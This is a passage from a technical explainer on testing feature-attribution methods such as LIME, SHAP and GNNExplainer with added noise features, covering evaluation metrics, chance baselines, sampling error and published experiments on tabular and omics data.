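If income, debt and age all matter, borrower A's explanation includes two of the three, so $P = 0.67$. Shi and colleagues call this measure functional precision. If all the other columns are noise, $P = 1 - N_k/k$, so it gives the same information as the noise count. The measure is less suitable for real tables, where some of the original columns may be useless. A correct method would score both those columns and the noise zero, and could lose points depending on how the software breaks the tie.

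### Scores for the real features

To check whether the real features have kept their order, the tester can remove the noise from the new ranking and compare what is left with the old ranking. Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if features $i$ and $j$ are in the same order in both rankings, and −1 if their order has reversed. The weighted version is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

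and plain Kendall's tau is the special case in which every weight is 1. Both run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings. A common choice is $w_{ij} = 1/r_i + 1/r_j$, where $r_i$ is the rank of feature $i$, so that changes near the top count for more.

With three features, the pair in first and second place has a weight of 1.5, the pair in first and third 1.33, and the pair in second and third 0.83. If income and debt, in first and second place, swap, $\tau_w$ is (−1.5 + 1.33 + 0.83)/3.67 = 0.18. If debt and age, in second and third, swap instead, $\tau_w$ is 0.55. Plain tau is 0.33 in both cases.

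*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted version to study SHAP scores for molecules in virus-infected lung cells after adding up to 4,000 noise features. *MCIR* (2026) reports $1 - \tau$ for the original features, where 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal. That experiment adds near copies of a real feature, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.995, so it tests sensitivity to redundant information rather than to noise.

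Tau can stay at 1 while the scores change a lot. In the borrower's table, income, debt and age stay in the same order although income's score fell by 6 points. Claborne and colleagues also compared average absolute scores, which would reveal such a drop.

Claborne and colleagues found that ranks varied considerably between training runs, and even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell from the top 1% toward the middle. If the tester retrains the model after adding noise, a tau of 0.7 therefore means little by itself. The tester should compare it with the tau between two models trained on the original data with different random starting weights, which may be no higher.

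### What random choice would give

A noise count also needs something to compare it with. Suppose there are $d$ features in total, $q$ of them noise, and a method picks its top $k$ at random. Each place in the top $k$ then has a probability of $q/d$ of going to a noise feature. Adding up the $k$ places gives the chance level:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_k] = k \cdot \frac{q}{d}$$

For the borrower's table with $k = 3$ this is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so one noise feature in the top three is barely better than chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiSE*, use a citation dataset with 128 real features and add 30% more as noise, which makes 38 noise features among 166. A random top 10 contains 10 × 38/166 ≈ 2.3 of them, and a random top 20 about 4.6. (The 30% is relative to the real features. As a share of all the features the noise makes up 23%, so multiplying 10 by 0.3 would give the wrong level.)

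The other scores have chance levels too. With five columns, one of them noise, a random ranking gives a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46. If all features get the same score on average, the signal mass is the real features' share of the columns. That share is 0.5 with one noise feature per real feature and 0.09 with ten, so a signal mass of 0.5 would be poor in the first case and good in the second.

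If a test adds very few noise features, almost any method will look good. *GraphLIME* adds 10 to the Cora citation dataset, which has 1,433 real features. A random top 10 would contain 0.07 noise features on average, and 93% of random explanations would contain none. But *GraphLIME* reports that its random explainer mostly picked between one and four noise features. The paper does not state $k$ for this experiment. Unless the random explainer drew from a smaller set of features, the formula implies a $k$ between about 140 and 580, which is more features than most people would read.

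### When too few real features matter

A fixed $k$ can force even a perfect method to include noise. Suppose borrower A's result depends on income alone. A perfect method ranks income first and gives zero to the other four columns, two of which are noise. If $k$ is 3, two of those four columns must fill the remaining places, so the top three contains one noise feature on average, compared with 1.2 if all three were chosen at random.

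In general, if the model uses $m$ features for a case, all of them real, and the software breaks ties at random, a perfect method with $k > m$ gets

$$\mathbb{E}[N_k] = (k - m)\,\frac{q}{d - m}$$

If a model uses four of 166 features and 38 of the others are noise, a perfect method would put an average of 1.4 noise features in the top 10 and 3.8 in the top 20. The chance levels are 2.3 and 4.6, so a perfect method would look mediocre in the top 10 and worse in the top 20. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, an explanation with a small $k$ may leave out features that matter.

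One solution is to count only features with nonzero scores. This suits methods that set most weights to exactly zero, but the chance level then has to be calculated from the number of features the method returned. For a method that returns four of the 166 features, it is 0.9 rather than 2.3. Antwarg and colleagues let the length of the explanation vary. They tried taking the features with SHAP values above the mean, those above the median, and the top five. The mean adapts to the case, since one dominant feature can raise it above all the others, whereas roughly half of the features lie above the median however few of them matter.

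Researchers can avoid this problem if they know the correct explanation. In a separate experiment, Duval and Malliaros built graphs in which they knew which nodes determined the label, and set $k$ to the number of those nodes.

### Testing a method against chance

The simplest comparison is to run a random explainer on the same cases with the same $k$. The difference between the average counts shows how much noise the method avoids. Cliff's delta expresses how consistently it does so. For counts $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the method and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ from the random explainer,

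$$\delta = \frac{\#(a_i > b_j) - \#(a_i < b_j)}{n\,m}$$

where # is the number of pairs. If the method includes 0, 1 and 1 noise features in three explanations and the random explainer includes 1, 2 and 3, the method has the lower count in seven of the nine pairs and ties in the other two. Delta is therefore −7/9, or −0.78. A value of −1 means that every explanation from the method contained less noise than every random one, and 0 means that neither tended to contain more.

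Li and colleagues report delta for each method against a random explainer. Delta is useful alongside a significance test because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough explanations. But it ignores the size of the differences, so it is best to report the average number of noise features as well. For example, a method that always includes two noise features gets a delta of −1 against one that always includes three, and so does a method that never includes any.

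*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* combines delta with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between two methods on each prompt tend to favor one method. It also applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons, since one of them may look significant by chance. The random baseline assigns each part of the prompt a random score, scaled so the scores sum to 1, so in a prompt with eight parts the noise gets 12.5% on average.

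These calculations can exaggerate the evidence if they treat every explanation as an independent trial. With 38 noise features among 166, a random top 10 has about a 7% chance of containing no noise. A method that picked ten features at random and listed the same ten for all 200 nodes would have that same 7% chance of a perfect score on all 200. It is safer to average the noise-feature counts within each repeat of the experiment and treat each average as one data point. If ten repeats with fresh noise in random positions all average well below the 2.3 expected by chance, luck is an unlikely explanation.

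For a fixed model, beating chance is a very low standard. A method can stay well below the chance level and still wrongly give the noise a nonzero score in every explanation.

### Why a useless explanation can pass

If the attribution method were replaced with a fixed list that ranked income first, debt second, age third and anything else below them, noise would never appear in the top three and Kendall's tau would always be 1. The list would be the same for every borrower and every model, including a model that depended heavily on the random numbers.

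A method that scores everything zero also does well. It has both the dummy property and null-player-out, since the noise gets zero and the real features' scores never change. Its top three depends only on how the software breaks ties. If the software takes columns from left to right and the noise is on the right, the noise count is zero as well. (The signal mass would at least expose this method, because it would require dividing zero by zero.)

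A method that always gives the same explanation, like the one in the loan example that gave every column 12.5 points, also passes tests that make small changes to the input values. For this reason, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures both sensitivity to small changes and infidelity, which is how far the scores are from predicting the actual change in output when someone perturbs the input. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also warns against using sensitivity alone. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), a study of malware detectors for Android phones, gives the example of edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without using the model.

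Some researchers who run noise tests acknowledge this limitation. Duval and Malliaros say their test checks that the explainer does not give a bad explanation, not that it gives the correct one. The study of code-writing models calls low scores on noise necessary but not sufficient, and adds a survey of 37 people with software or machine-learning experience. A survey can show whether people find explanations plausible and useful, but people may agree with an explanation that misdescribes the model.

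### Adding a feature that must matter

A noise test therefore needs a companion test in which some feature has to score high. If we only add a feature that predicts the label, the model might ignore it and use the existing features instead. Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the existing features less useful. For a yes-or-no label, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original features has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then add a feature that depends on the new label.

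The lender could do this with $r = 0.5$, which amounts to labeling each borrower "repaid" or "not repaid" by coin toss. The lender then adds a column called "code", with 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "not repaid", and trains a new model. No model can predict coin tosses from income, debt and age, so if the new model correctly predicts the labels of 95% of new borrowers, it must be using the code. The fixed list with income at the top and the method that scores everything zero now both fail.

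There must be enough new borrowers to rule out luck. A model that guessed would get at least nine of ten borrowers right about 1% of the time, but its chance of getting 95% of 200 right would be practically zero.

The tester must also carefully identify which parts of the input deserve credit. Zhou and colleagues describe pictures with a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A model may recognize the second class because the top has no watermark. High scores for the empty top edge would then be correct, so the researchers count attribution anywhere a watermark could have been.

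A fixed list with the code in first place would still pass both tests. A test can catch it only if the important feature varies from case to case. Shi and colleagues do this in some of their image data by pasting a small picture at a random position on a larger background, so no fixed map of important pixels can be right for every image. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) instead compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs.

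A drawback of tests with planted features is that they require a model trained for the purpose. The lender learns how well the method explains a model of coin tosses, and has to assume that the method works about as well on the model that decides real applications. A fixed-model noise test doesn't require this assumption, because the lender can run it directly on the model that decides real applications.

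## Why do some methods give weight to a feature that the model ignores?

Whether an attribution method gives a score to a noise feature that the model ignores depends on how the method calculates its scores. Take again the model $f^+(x, r) = f(x)$, where $r$ is the noise. Four methods build the score of $r$ entirely from slopes or differences that come from changing $r$, and all of those are zero:

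| Method | Score of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Input gradients | $\partial f(x)/\partial r = 0$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(r - r')\int_0^1 0\,d\alpha = 0$ |
| Feature ablation | $f(x) - f(x) = 0$ |
| Shapley values by permutation sampling | average of $v(S \cup \{r\}) - v(S) = 0$ |

(Some methods for images modify the gradients, which can break the guarantee in the first row.)

Permutation sampling estimates marginal Shapley values from a few random orders of the features instead of all possible orders. A noise feature that the model ignores gets exactly zero even from a single order, provided that the predictions with and without it use the same replacement values for the unknown features. Estimates for the features that the model uses can still be wrong. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) gives a five-feature example that uses one random order and its reverse. Three of the features have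 exact values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, but the estimates were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. An added noise feature would have scored exactly zero in the same run, so a zero for noise is not evidence that the other scores are accurate.

### LIME's sampling error

LIME fits all its weights together by regression on randomly altered copies of the input. Consider the model $2a + 4ab$ at $a = b = 1$, where switching a feature off sets it to 0. If all four on/off combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is $4a + 2b - 1$. This fit is too low by 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both on or both off, and too high by 1 when only one is on.

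Suppose we add a column $r$ that the model ignores, and LIME makes 100 copies, with $r$ on in 50 of them. By chance, $a$ and $b$ might match in 28 of those 50 copies but in 22 of the other 50. The outputs would then average 0.12 above the fitted line when $r$ is on and 0.12 below it when $r$ is off, so the regression can reduce its error by giving $r$ a weight of about 0.24.

The typical size of this error is easy to derive. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the misses and $n$ the number of copies. The column is on in about $n/2$ copies and off in the rest, and the average miss in each half has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n/2}$. The weight of $r$ is the difference between the two averages, so its standard error is

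$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{n}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the example, the standard error is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, so a weight of 0.24 is not unusual. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, $s = 0.1$ and $n = 5{,}000$ give a standard error of about 0.0028. The largest of 100 noise weights is typically about 2.7 times that, or 0.008. A real feature that changes the predicted probability by half a percentage point can therefore rank below a noise feature. With 1,000 noise columns, the largest weight would be about 0.010, so having ten times as many makes this problem only slightly worse.

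The derivation assumes that all copies count equally and that the switches are independent and on half the time. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default for tables, which differs somewhat. LIME divides each numerical column into four bins with equally many training examples, and a switch is on if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original. The switches are still independent, but each is on only a quarter of the time. The standard error for a switch that is on with probability $p$ is $s/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so it is about 15% larger at a quarter than at a half.

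The error disappears if the linear fit is exact. The lender's original formula is linear, so if "off" always means the average income, debt or age, LIME gives the random number a weight of exactly zero. If LIME instead draws a new income for every copy, as it does by default, copies with the same switches get different outputs and $s$ is no longer zero.

For real models, $s$ can be large. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied LIME to a random forest that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the median explanation, the linear fit accounted for only 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output, leaving 45.5% that could produce chance weights.

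### What happens with unlimited copies

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's scores for tables settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and that the value for an ignored feature is zero. The proof depends on how LIME weights its copies. If $k$ is the number of columns that are off in a copy, its weight is

$$\pi = e^{-k/(2\nu^2)} = \prod_j e^{-(1 - z_j)/(2\nu^2)}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if column $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $\nu$ is the kernel width. The weight is a product with one factor per column, and LIME draws the columns independently. The switch for an ignored column is therefore unrelated to the output and to all the other factors. The weighted average output is the same whether the switch is on or off, which leaves nothing for the regression to fit.

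Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a model of wine quality that ignored six of its columns. Over 100 runs, the weights of those six columns scattered around zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows, for linear models and a slightly simplified LIME, that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of perturbed copies of the input. LIME therefore has the dummy property, which means giving zero weight to features the model ignores, in the limit of many copies, but usually not for any number used in practice.

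Noise can also outrank a real feature because the real feature's score is too low. For a linear model, LIME compares a column's average value in the input's bin with its average in the other bins. If the input lies in the middle bin of an evenly spread column, the two averages are equal and the score is zero, however much the model relies on the column. In one experiment in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, increasing the number of bins from four to five brought the scores of all ten features of a linear model close to zero. Even a tiny sampling error would then put a noise column at the top of the ranking.

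### Noise columns and the kernel width

LIME weights each copy by how many of its columns are off, and a noise column counts as much as any other. Two copies with the same income, debt and age can therefore get different weights because their noise values differ.

How much this matters depends on the kernel width. Suppose we explain $2a + 4ab$ with $\nu^2 = 1.5$, so that each column that is off multiplies a copy's weight by 0.72. With two columns, the weights are fairly similar. If we add 100 ignored columns and keep the same width, most copies have between 41 and 61 columns off, and the weights at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of almost 800. A small share of the copies then dominates the regression.

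LIME's default avoids this by making the width grow with the number of columns $d$. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$, which is where the 1.5 for two columns comes from. But changing the width can change the scores of the real features. If each column is off half the time and multiplies the weight by $q$ when it is off, LIME's scores with unlimited copies are $2 + 4/(1+q)$ for $a$ and $4/(1+q)$ for $b$:

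| | 2 columns | 102 columns, fixed width | 102 columns, default width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu^2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 76.5 |
| Score of $a$ | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.01 |
| Score of $b$ | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.01 |
| Effective number of copies out of 5,000 | 4,740 | 320 | 4,995 |

The last row is $(\sum \pi)^2/\sum \pi^2$, the number of equally weighted copies that would be about as informative. With the fixed width, LIME has the null-player-out property in the limit, but the standard error is almost four times as large as with the default. With the default width, the noise gets small weights, but $a$ and $b$ each lose about 0.3 points although the model has not changed, and more copies would not fix that. The shift occurs only in models with interactions such as $4ab$. If the model adds up a function of each column, the limit does not depend on the width. A tester who wants to know whether the real features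 keep their scores should therefore set the width by hand and use more copies.

For images, LIME's features are patches of the picture, and its default width is fixed at 0.25. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate that for an image with 20 patches, a copy with half its patches off has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and a copy with one patch off about $10^{-7}$. Only about two copies in 100,000 have fewer than two patches off. LIME also uses a ridge penalty, which pulls all weights toward zero. Because almost every copy has a negligible weight, this penalty dominates the result.

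Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs. With more than 2,000 copies, the top 20 patches from different seeds had an overlap of about 0.4 (shared patches divided by all patches in either list), or about 11 of 20 patches in common. A larger width made LIME much more stable.

Their alternative counts all copies equally but draws more of them close to the original image, so that each patch is on with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width. They report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies. But at the default width, a patch would be off only about once in nine million draws, so almost every copy would be the unaltered image. Some of the stability at that width may be due to the regression having nothing to fit. The results at larger widths are better evidence for the method.

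### Kernel SHAP with a limited budget

Kernel SHAP's regression would give ignored features a score of exactly zero if it used every subset of the features. In practice, the software samples a few thousand subsets, so noise features can get random scores, as they do in LIME. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, errors in the noise features' scores can also cause errors in the real features' scores.

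Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this error, too, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also show that the estimates are exact if the features do not interact and the sample contains enough different subsets. If the software pairs each subset with its complement (the features that the subset leaves out), the estimates are also exact for interactions between two features, such as $4ab$, but not for interactions among three or more.

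Their five-feature example shows roughly how large this error is. The model's output is the sum of two parts. The first part depends on the first two features and has no interactions beyond pairs, and the second depends on the other three features. With 100 random samples and pairing, Kernel SHAP gave the first feature −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815. For a given sample, the estimate for a sum of two functions is the sum of their estimates. The estimate for the first part is exact, so the whole error of −0.044 comes from the second part, which ignores the first feature. If the second part were the entire model, the first feature would be pure noise but would still score −0.044. For comparison, the smallest exact score in the example, by magnitude, is −0.183.

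More samples reduce the error. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reports that, in tests on a census income prediction, the error came mostly from random variation rather than bias. With pairing, both were close to zero after 256 samples.

Permutation sampling looks better than Kernel SHAP in a noise test because it always gives the noise a score of zero. But it needs many more model evaluations for each random order than Kernel SHAP needs for each subset. In an example with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that Kernel SHAP was more efficient for a given number of evaluations. A noise test can therefore favor the method that estimates the real features' scores less accurately.

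### Learned masks

Some methods learn their scores by gradient descent. GNNExplainer, a method for graph neural networks, multiplies each feature by a mask value between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the mask to preserve the model's prediction while keeping the mask values small. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L(m) = L_{\text{pred}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

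where $\sigma(m_i)$ is the mask value and score of feature $i$, $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures the damage to the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Masking an ignored feature does not affect the prediction, so only the penalty contributes to its slope:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_r} = \lambda\,\sigma(m_r)\big(1 - \sigma(m_r)\big)$$

Without the penalty, the mask value would stay where it started, so starting at $m_r = 0$ would give the noise feature a score of 0.5. With the penalty, the score falls slowly. For $\lambda = 1$ and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, it is 0.44 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 1,000. The noise feature's score thus depends on the starting value, the penalty and the number of steps, not on the model.

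The mask value of a real feature with a very weak effect on the prediction drifts down in much the same way, and if the starting values are random, it may end up below that of a noise feature. Averaging over many runs brings an ignored feature's weight close to zero in LIME, where the weight is as likely to be negative as positive, but it does not remove the error from mask values, which are always positive. Training for longer or with a stronger penalty does remove it, although a stronger penalty also lowers the mask values of real features.

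### Fitting a model's decisions with noise

A surrogate model can match the original model closely even when the surrogate's features are nearly useless. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) showed this with neural networks that classify handwritten digits and movie reviews. The networks took the original images and texts as input, while LIME explained their decisions using a second set of features, such as images shrunk to 20 × 20 pixels or counts of the words in a review. The researchers then added more and more Gaussian noise to this second set.

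The networks never received the noise as input, so their decisions did not change. LIME's surrogates still matched those decisions almost perfectly at every noise level, "essentially using pure noise," in the researchers' words.

Overfitting in regression helps explain how this is possible. A linear model fitted to $d$ pure noise features on $n$ equally weighted examples will, on average, appear to explain $d/(n-1)$ of the variation. With 400 random pixels, that is 80% for 500 examples and 8% for 5,000. A narrow kernel increases this share because it reduces the effective number of examples. Checking the fit on new examples would expose the overfitting.

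The experiment shows that a surrogate's close fit is poor evidence that its weights mean anything. It does not show that LIME would give an added noise column a high score, because the noise was in the surrogate's inputs and not in the model's. In normal use, LIME's switches control the model's input, so a switch for a real feature has a real connection to the output.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' solution is a network that has to make its predictions through the linear explanation. Its accuracy fell as they added noise, which at least alerts the user to the problem. However, using this network means replacing the original model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

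### Reducing the error

Halving LIME's sampling error takes four times as many copies. Reducing the largest of 100 noise weights from 0.008 to 0.001 would take about 60 times as many, or 300,000 evaluations of the model for one explanation. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to choose the number of copies automatically, but Tan and colleagues note that this adds substantially to the computing time. Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable without extra computation, but each noise feature then gets the same wrong weight every time.

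A Lasso penalty in LIME's regression makes the explanation sparse by setting small weights to exactly zero. Removing 100 noise columns in the earlier example would require a cutoff of about 0.008, which would also remove every real effect smaller than that and shrink the others. Sparsity can also be hard to notice. The SHAP library applies a feature-selection step by default that can return scores of exactly zero, so Patel turned it off. A perfect result for Kernel SHAP in a noise test might be due to that step.

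**Significance tests.** Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, propose a test called MeTFA that works with any attribution method. It adds slight random noise to the input values several times, explains each version, and counts how often a feature's score exceeds a threshold $h$. If the feature's median score is no higher than $h$, each explanation has at most a 50% chance of exceeding it, so the probability of $k$ or more successes in $N$ explanations is at most

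$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\,0.5^N$$

when $k$ is more than half of $N$. At the usual 5% level, the test needs at least five explanations, all above the threshold. Gan and colleagues use ten by default because with five too few features reach significance. With ten, at least nine must exceed the threshold, which has a probability of 1.1% for a feature whose median is exactly $h$.

The main drawback is that everything takes ten times as long. But Gan and colleagues also get a confidence interval for each score, and they average the scores inside it to produce a smoother explanation. For RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, this reduced the standard deviation of the scores from about 0.12 to 0.05 on 100 images.

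The test has two limitations that matter for noise features. First, it treats each feature separately. If $h$ is zero and LIME's weights for 100 ignored features are equally likely to be positive or negative, about one of the 100 will pass by chance. Correcting for 100 comparisons raises the minimum number of explanations from five to 11. Second, the test only accounts for random variation. If a learned mask gives an ignored feature about 0.13 every time, that feature would pass with $h = 0$. Gan and colleagues instead choose $h$ by splitting the scores into a high group and a low group, which should usually catch such a feature.

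A less demanding precaution is to run the method several times on the same input before adding any noise, to see how much the scores change by themselves. Patel did this for 120 people in the census data, using 5,000 copies per LIME explanation. Between two runs, the score for age typically changed by 0.0022 with LIME and 0.0003 with Kernel SHAP. The two scores are in different units, but when Patel expressed age's score as a share of the total attribution, LIME still varied about five times as much as Kernel SHAP.

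The rank correlation between runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) also uses this correlation to measure LIME's consistency. The comparison between the two methods was unequal because Kernel SHAP used up to 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 subsets with 40 replacement rows each), while LIME used 5,000.

Patel then tried six ways of replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the repeated runs, LIME's other four changes might have looked like effects of the new age values.

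## What do the tests on tables of data find?

In most tests on tables, SHAP gives noise columns less weight than LIME does. But nearly all of these tests used a model retrained with the noise included, so the scores also depend on what the model learned from the noise. An early example is the test by Antwarg and colleagues, which used an anomaly detector.

### One random column in an anomaly detector

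Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary records learns how the columns usually go together, so a record it reconstructs badly is probably unusual. The anomaly score is the total reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the record and its reconstruction, summed over all columns.

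Antwarg and colleagues explain a high score by starting with the columns that have the largest errors. For each one, they use Kernel SHAP to find which inputs led to the network's reconstructed value. They then separate the inputs that contributed to the anomaly from those that offset it.

The noise test replaced one real column at a time with uniform random values within the column's original range, and the autoencoder was then retrained. Kernel SHAP and LIME were each used to explain the anomalies, and this was repeated five times for each noise feature. The data were credit-card transactions and the KDD Cup records of network connections, some of which are attacks.

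Each explanation becomes an ordered list of the badly reconstructed columns and the columns that score highest as explanations of them, with no column repeated. In the paper's example, the list is F1, F2, F5, F3. Such a list could arise if F1 had the largest error, F2 and F5 had the highest scores for explaining it, and F3 was the first new column to come up for the next-largest error. The noise column's reciprocal rank would be 1/3 if it were F5 and 1/4 if it were F3.

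Kernel SHAP ranked the noise features lower than LIME did for every way of choosing the set (p < 0.001). The journal version, *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), also concludes that SHAP is more robust than LIME.

### The noise column's own error

An autoencoder is an awkward model for a noise test because it has to predict every column, including the noise. The random values are irrelevant to the other columns, but they are the correct output for their own column.

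They are also hard to reconstruct. Suppose we rescale the column to run from 0 to 1. If the random value does not get through the narrow layer, the network's best guess is always 0.5, and the average squared error is

$$\int_0^1 \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dr = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

Real columns are often much easier to reconstruct. Most card payments are tiny compared with the largest one, so on the same scale the amounts might have a standard deviation of 0.02. Always guessing the average would then give an error of only 0.0004, about 200 times smaller than for uniform values. Overwriting such a column with uniform values could easily make it one of the worst-reconstructed columns in the table.

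The noise can therefore enter the list through its own reconstruction error, before SHAP or LIME scores any features. This makes the absolute ranks hard to interpret. If the noise has the largest error in 30% of the explanations and comes first in those lists, its mean reciprocal rank is at least 0.30 even with a perfect explainer. If SHAP averaged 0.05 on the remaining lists and LIME 0.15, their overall figures would be 0.335 and 0.405. LIME's score would be three times SHAP's on the lists where the explainer affects the noise's rank, but only about 20% higher overall.

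The comparison between SHAP and LIME is more reliable, since both explain the same autoencoder and start from the same errors. If anything, the shared errors should make the two methods look more alike. But a method can rank the noise lower just by listing more columns ahead of it. Suppose F1 has the largest error and the noise the second-largest, and the columns explaining F1 are listed between them. If LIME lists two such columns, the noise is fourth, but if SHAP lists six, the noise is eighth. SHAP would look better although neither method gave the noise a score. This is mainly a concern when the cutoff is the mean or median score. SHAP also did better with the top five, so list length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

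The network may also reconstruct the noise well. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and an independent column with a large variance is one of those directions. The noise would then have a small error and take up space in the narrow layer that real columns could have used. More generally, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well, even far from the training data, so some go completely undetected. A tester should therefore record how often the noise column is among the worst-reconstructed ones. Checking the SHAP scores is not enough, because Antwarg and colleagues found that the columns with the highest SHAP values mostly matched those with the largest errors.

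Noise can also make the detector itself worse. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) describes a protocol from ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detectors, that adds irrelevant columns, up to half the number of real ones. At the highest level, unsupervised detectors can lose about 10% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how reliably anomalies get higher scores than normal records. One random column among dozens should lower AUC-ROC much less.

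### Twenty columns, mostly noise

A classifier avoids the problem of the noise column's own error, because it has to predict only the label. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made tables of 5,000 rows and 20 columns in which only the first five or six columns affected the label. He trained a neural network on each table and measured the share of total attribution that went to the noise columns:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
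|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
| Equal scores for all columns | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.700 |

SHAP again gave the noise features a smaller share of the attribution than LIME did, although the gap was tiny on the linear data. On the two nonlinear datasets, LIME's results were close to chance. LIME used only 1,000 altered copies per explanation, so some of the share it gave to noise is probably sampling error.

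But Integrated Gradients and input × gradient have no sampling error of this kind, and both give a column exactly zero if the network ignores it. Here they gave the noise columns between 25% and 54% of the attribution, so the network must have used those columns, and some of the attribution to them was correct. This is to be expected, because the network had memorized random disturbances that Katakam added to the scores that determine the labels, much as the Titanic forest memorized passengers. It got 100% of the training rows right, while its test accuracy on the nonlinear datasets was about 85%.

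That makes the winning method harder to judge. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own proposal. If $g_i$ is the vector of slopes for training row $i$, it computes the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

and keeps only the directions in which the network responds strongly across the training data. It then multiplies each new row's slopes by this reduced matrix before calculating the scores. If the network uses a noise column in one way for one row and in another way for the next, the filter removes much of that influence. The low noise share could therefore mean that AGOP-IxG hides something the network really does.

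Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets by replacing the highest-ranked columns with their averages, retraining, and measuring the loss of accuracy. All five methods performed about equally well, though AGOP-IxG came last by a very small margin on census income data.

### Thousands of noise features in virus data

Claborne and colleagues asked whether the real features keep their ranks. They had 60 samples of lung cells, half of them infected with influenza, and measurements of 138 metabolites (small molecules) and 4,896 proteins. Their network processed metabolites and proteins in separate branches and combined the branches to predict whether a sample was infected.

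They added 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and added none to the proteins. The noise came from normal distributions with means and variances taken from the real metabolites, which makes it close to matched noise. They trained ten networks at each noise level and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

The weighted Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings fell steadily as the number of noise features rose, but stayed generally high. The real metabolites' SHAP values also changed in size. When the researchers ranked metabolites and proteins together, the top metabolites tended to drop, so noise in one branch can make its real features look less important than those in the other.

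With so few samples, the network could learn many chance patterns. Among 4,000 random columns, the column that best matches the label across 60 samples typically has a correlation of about 0.47 with it. Claborne and colleagues also suspect that their networks used the noise. If so, SHAP's explanations may have reflected real changes in the models.

They then tried to stabilize the rankings by adjusting the layer sizes. The metabolite branch started with layers of 64 units, and the protein branch with layers of either 128 or 512. The fixed scheme kept these sizes at every noise level. The resized scheme enlarged the metabolite branch and shrank the protein branch as the number of noise features increased.

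| Initial protein layers | More stable rankings | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Resized | Near-perfect when fixed, worse with more noise when resized |
| 512 | Fixed | Stable |

Resizing made the rankings more stable with the smaller protein branch (128) and less stable with the larger one (512). With fixed layers, the rankings also changed less at 512 than at 128. Claborne and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may be less able to exploit noise. But the noise enters through the metabolite branch, which grows under resizing, so by their explanation the rankings should have become less stable at both sizes, not only at 512. The improvement at 128 is also doubtful, because the resized networks predicted worse.

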